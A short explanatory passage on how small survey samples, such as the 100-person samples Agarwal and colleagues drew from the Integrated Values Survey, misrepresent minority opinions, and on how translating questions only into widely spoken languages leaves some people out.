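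Small samples make this worse. In a sample of 100, a minority that makes up 5% of the population will have about five members, and an estimate of their opinion could easily be wrong by 40 percentage points. The Integrated Values Survey typically has at least 1,200 people per country, so the same minority would have about 60 members, and the margin of error would be roughly 13 points. Agarwal and colleagues used only 100 people to save money, and they say their method would work on the full survey. Using the full survey would recover some of the minorities that the smaller sample lost, but it would not help people who speak none of the languages the interviewers used, because the survey organisations translated their questions only into widely spoken ones.
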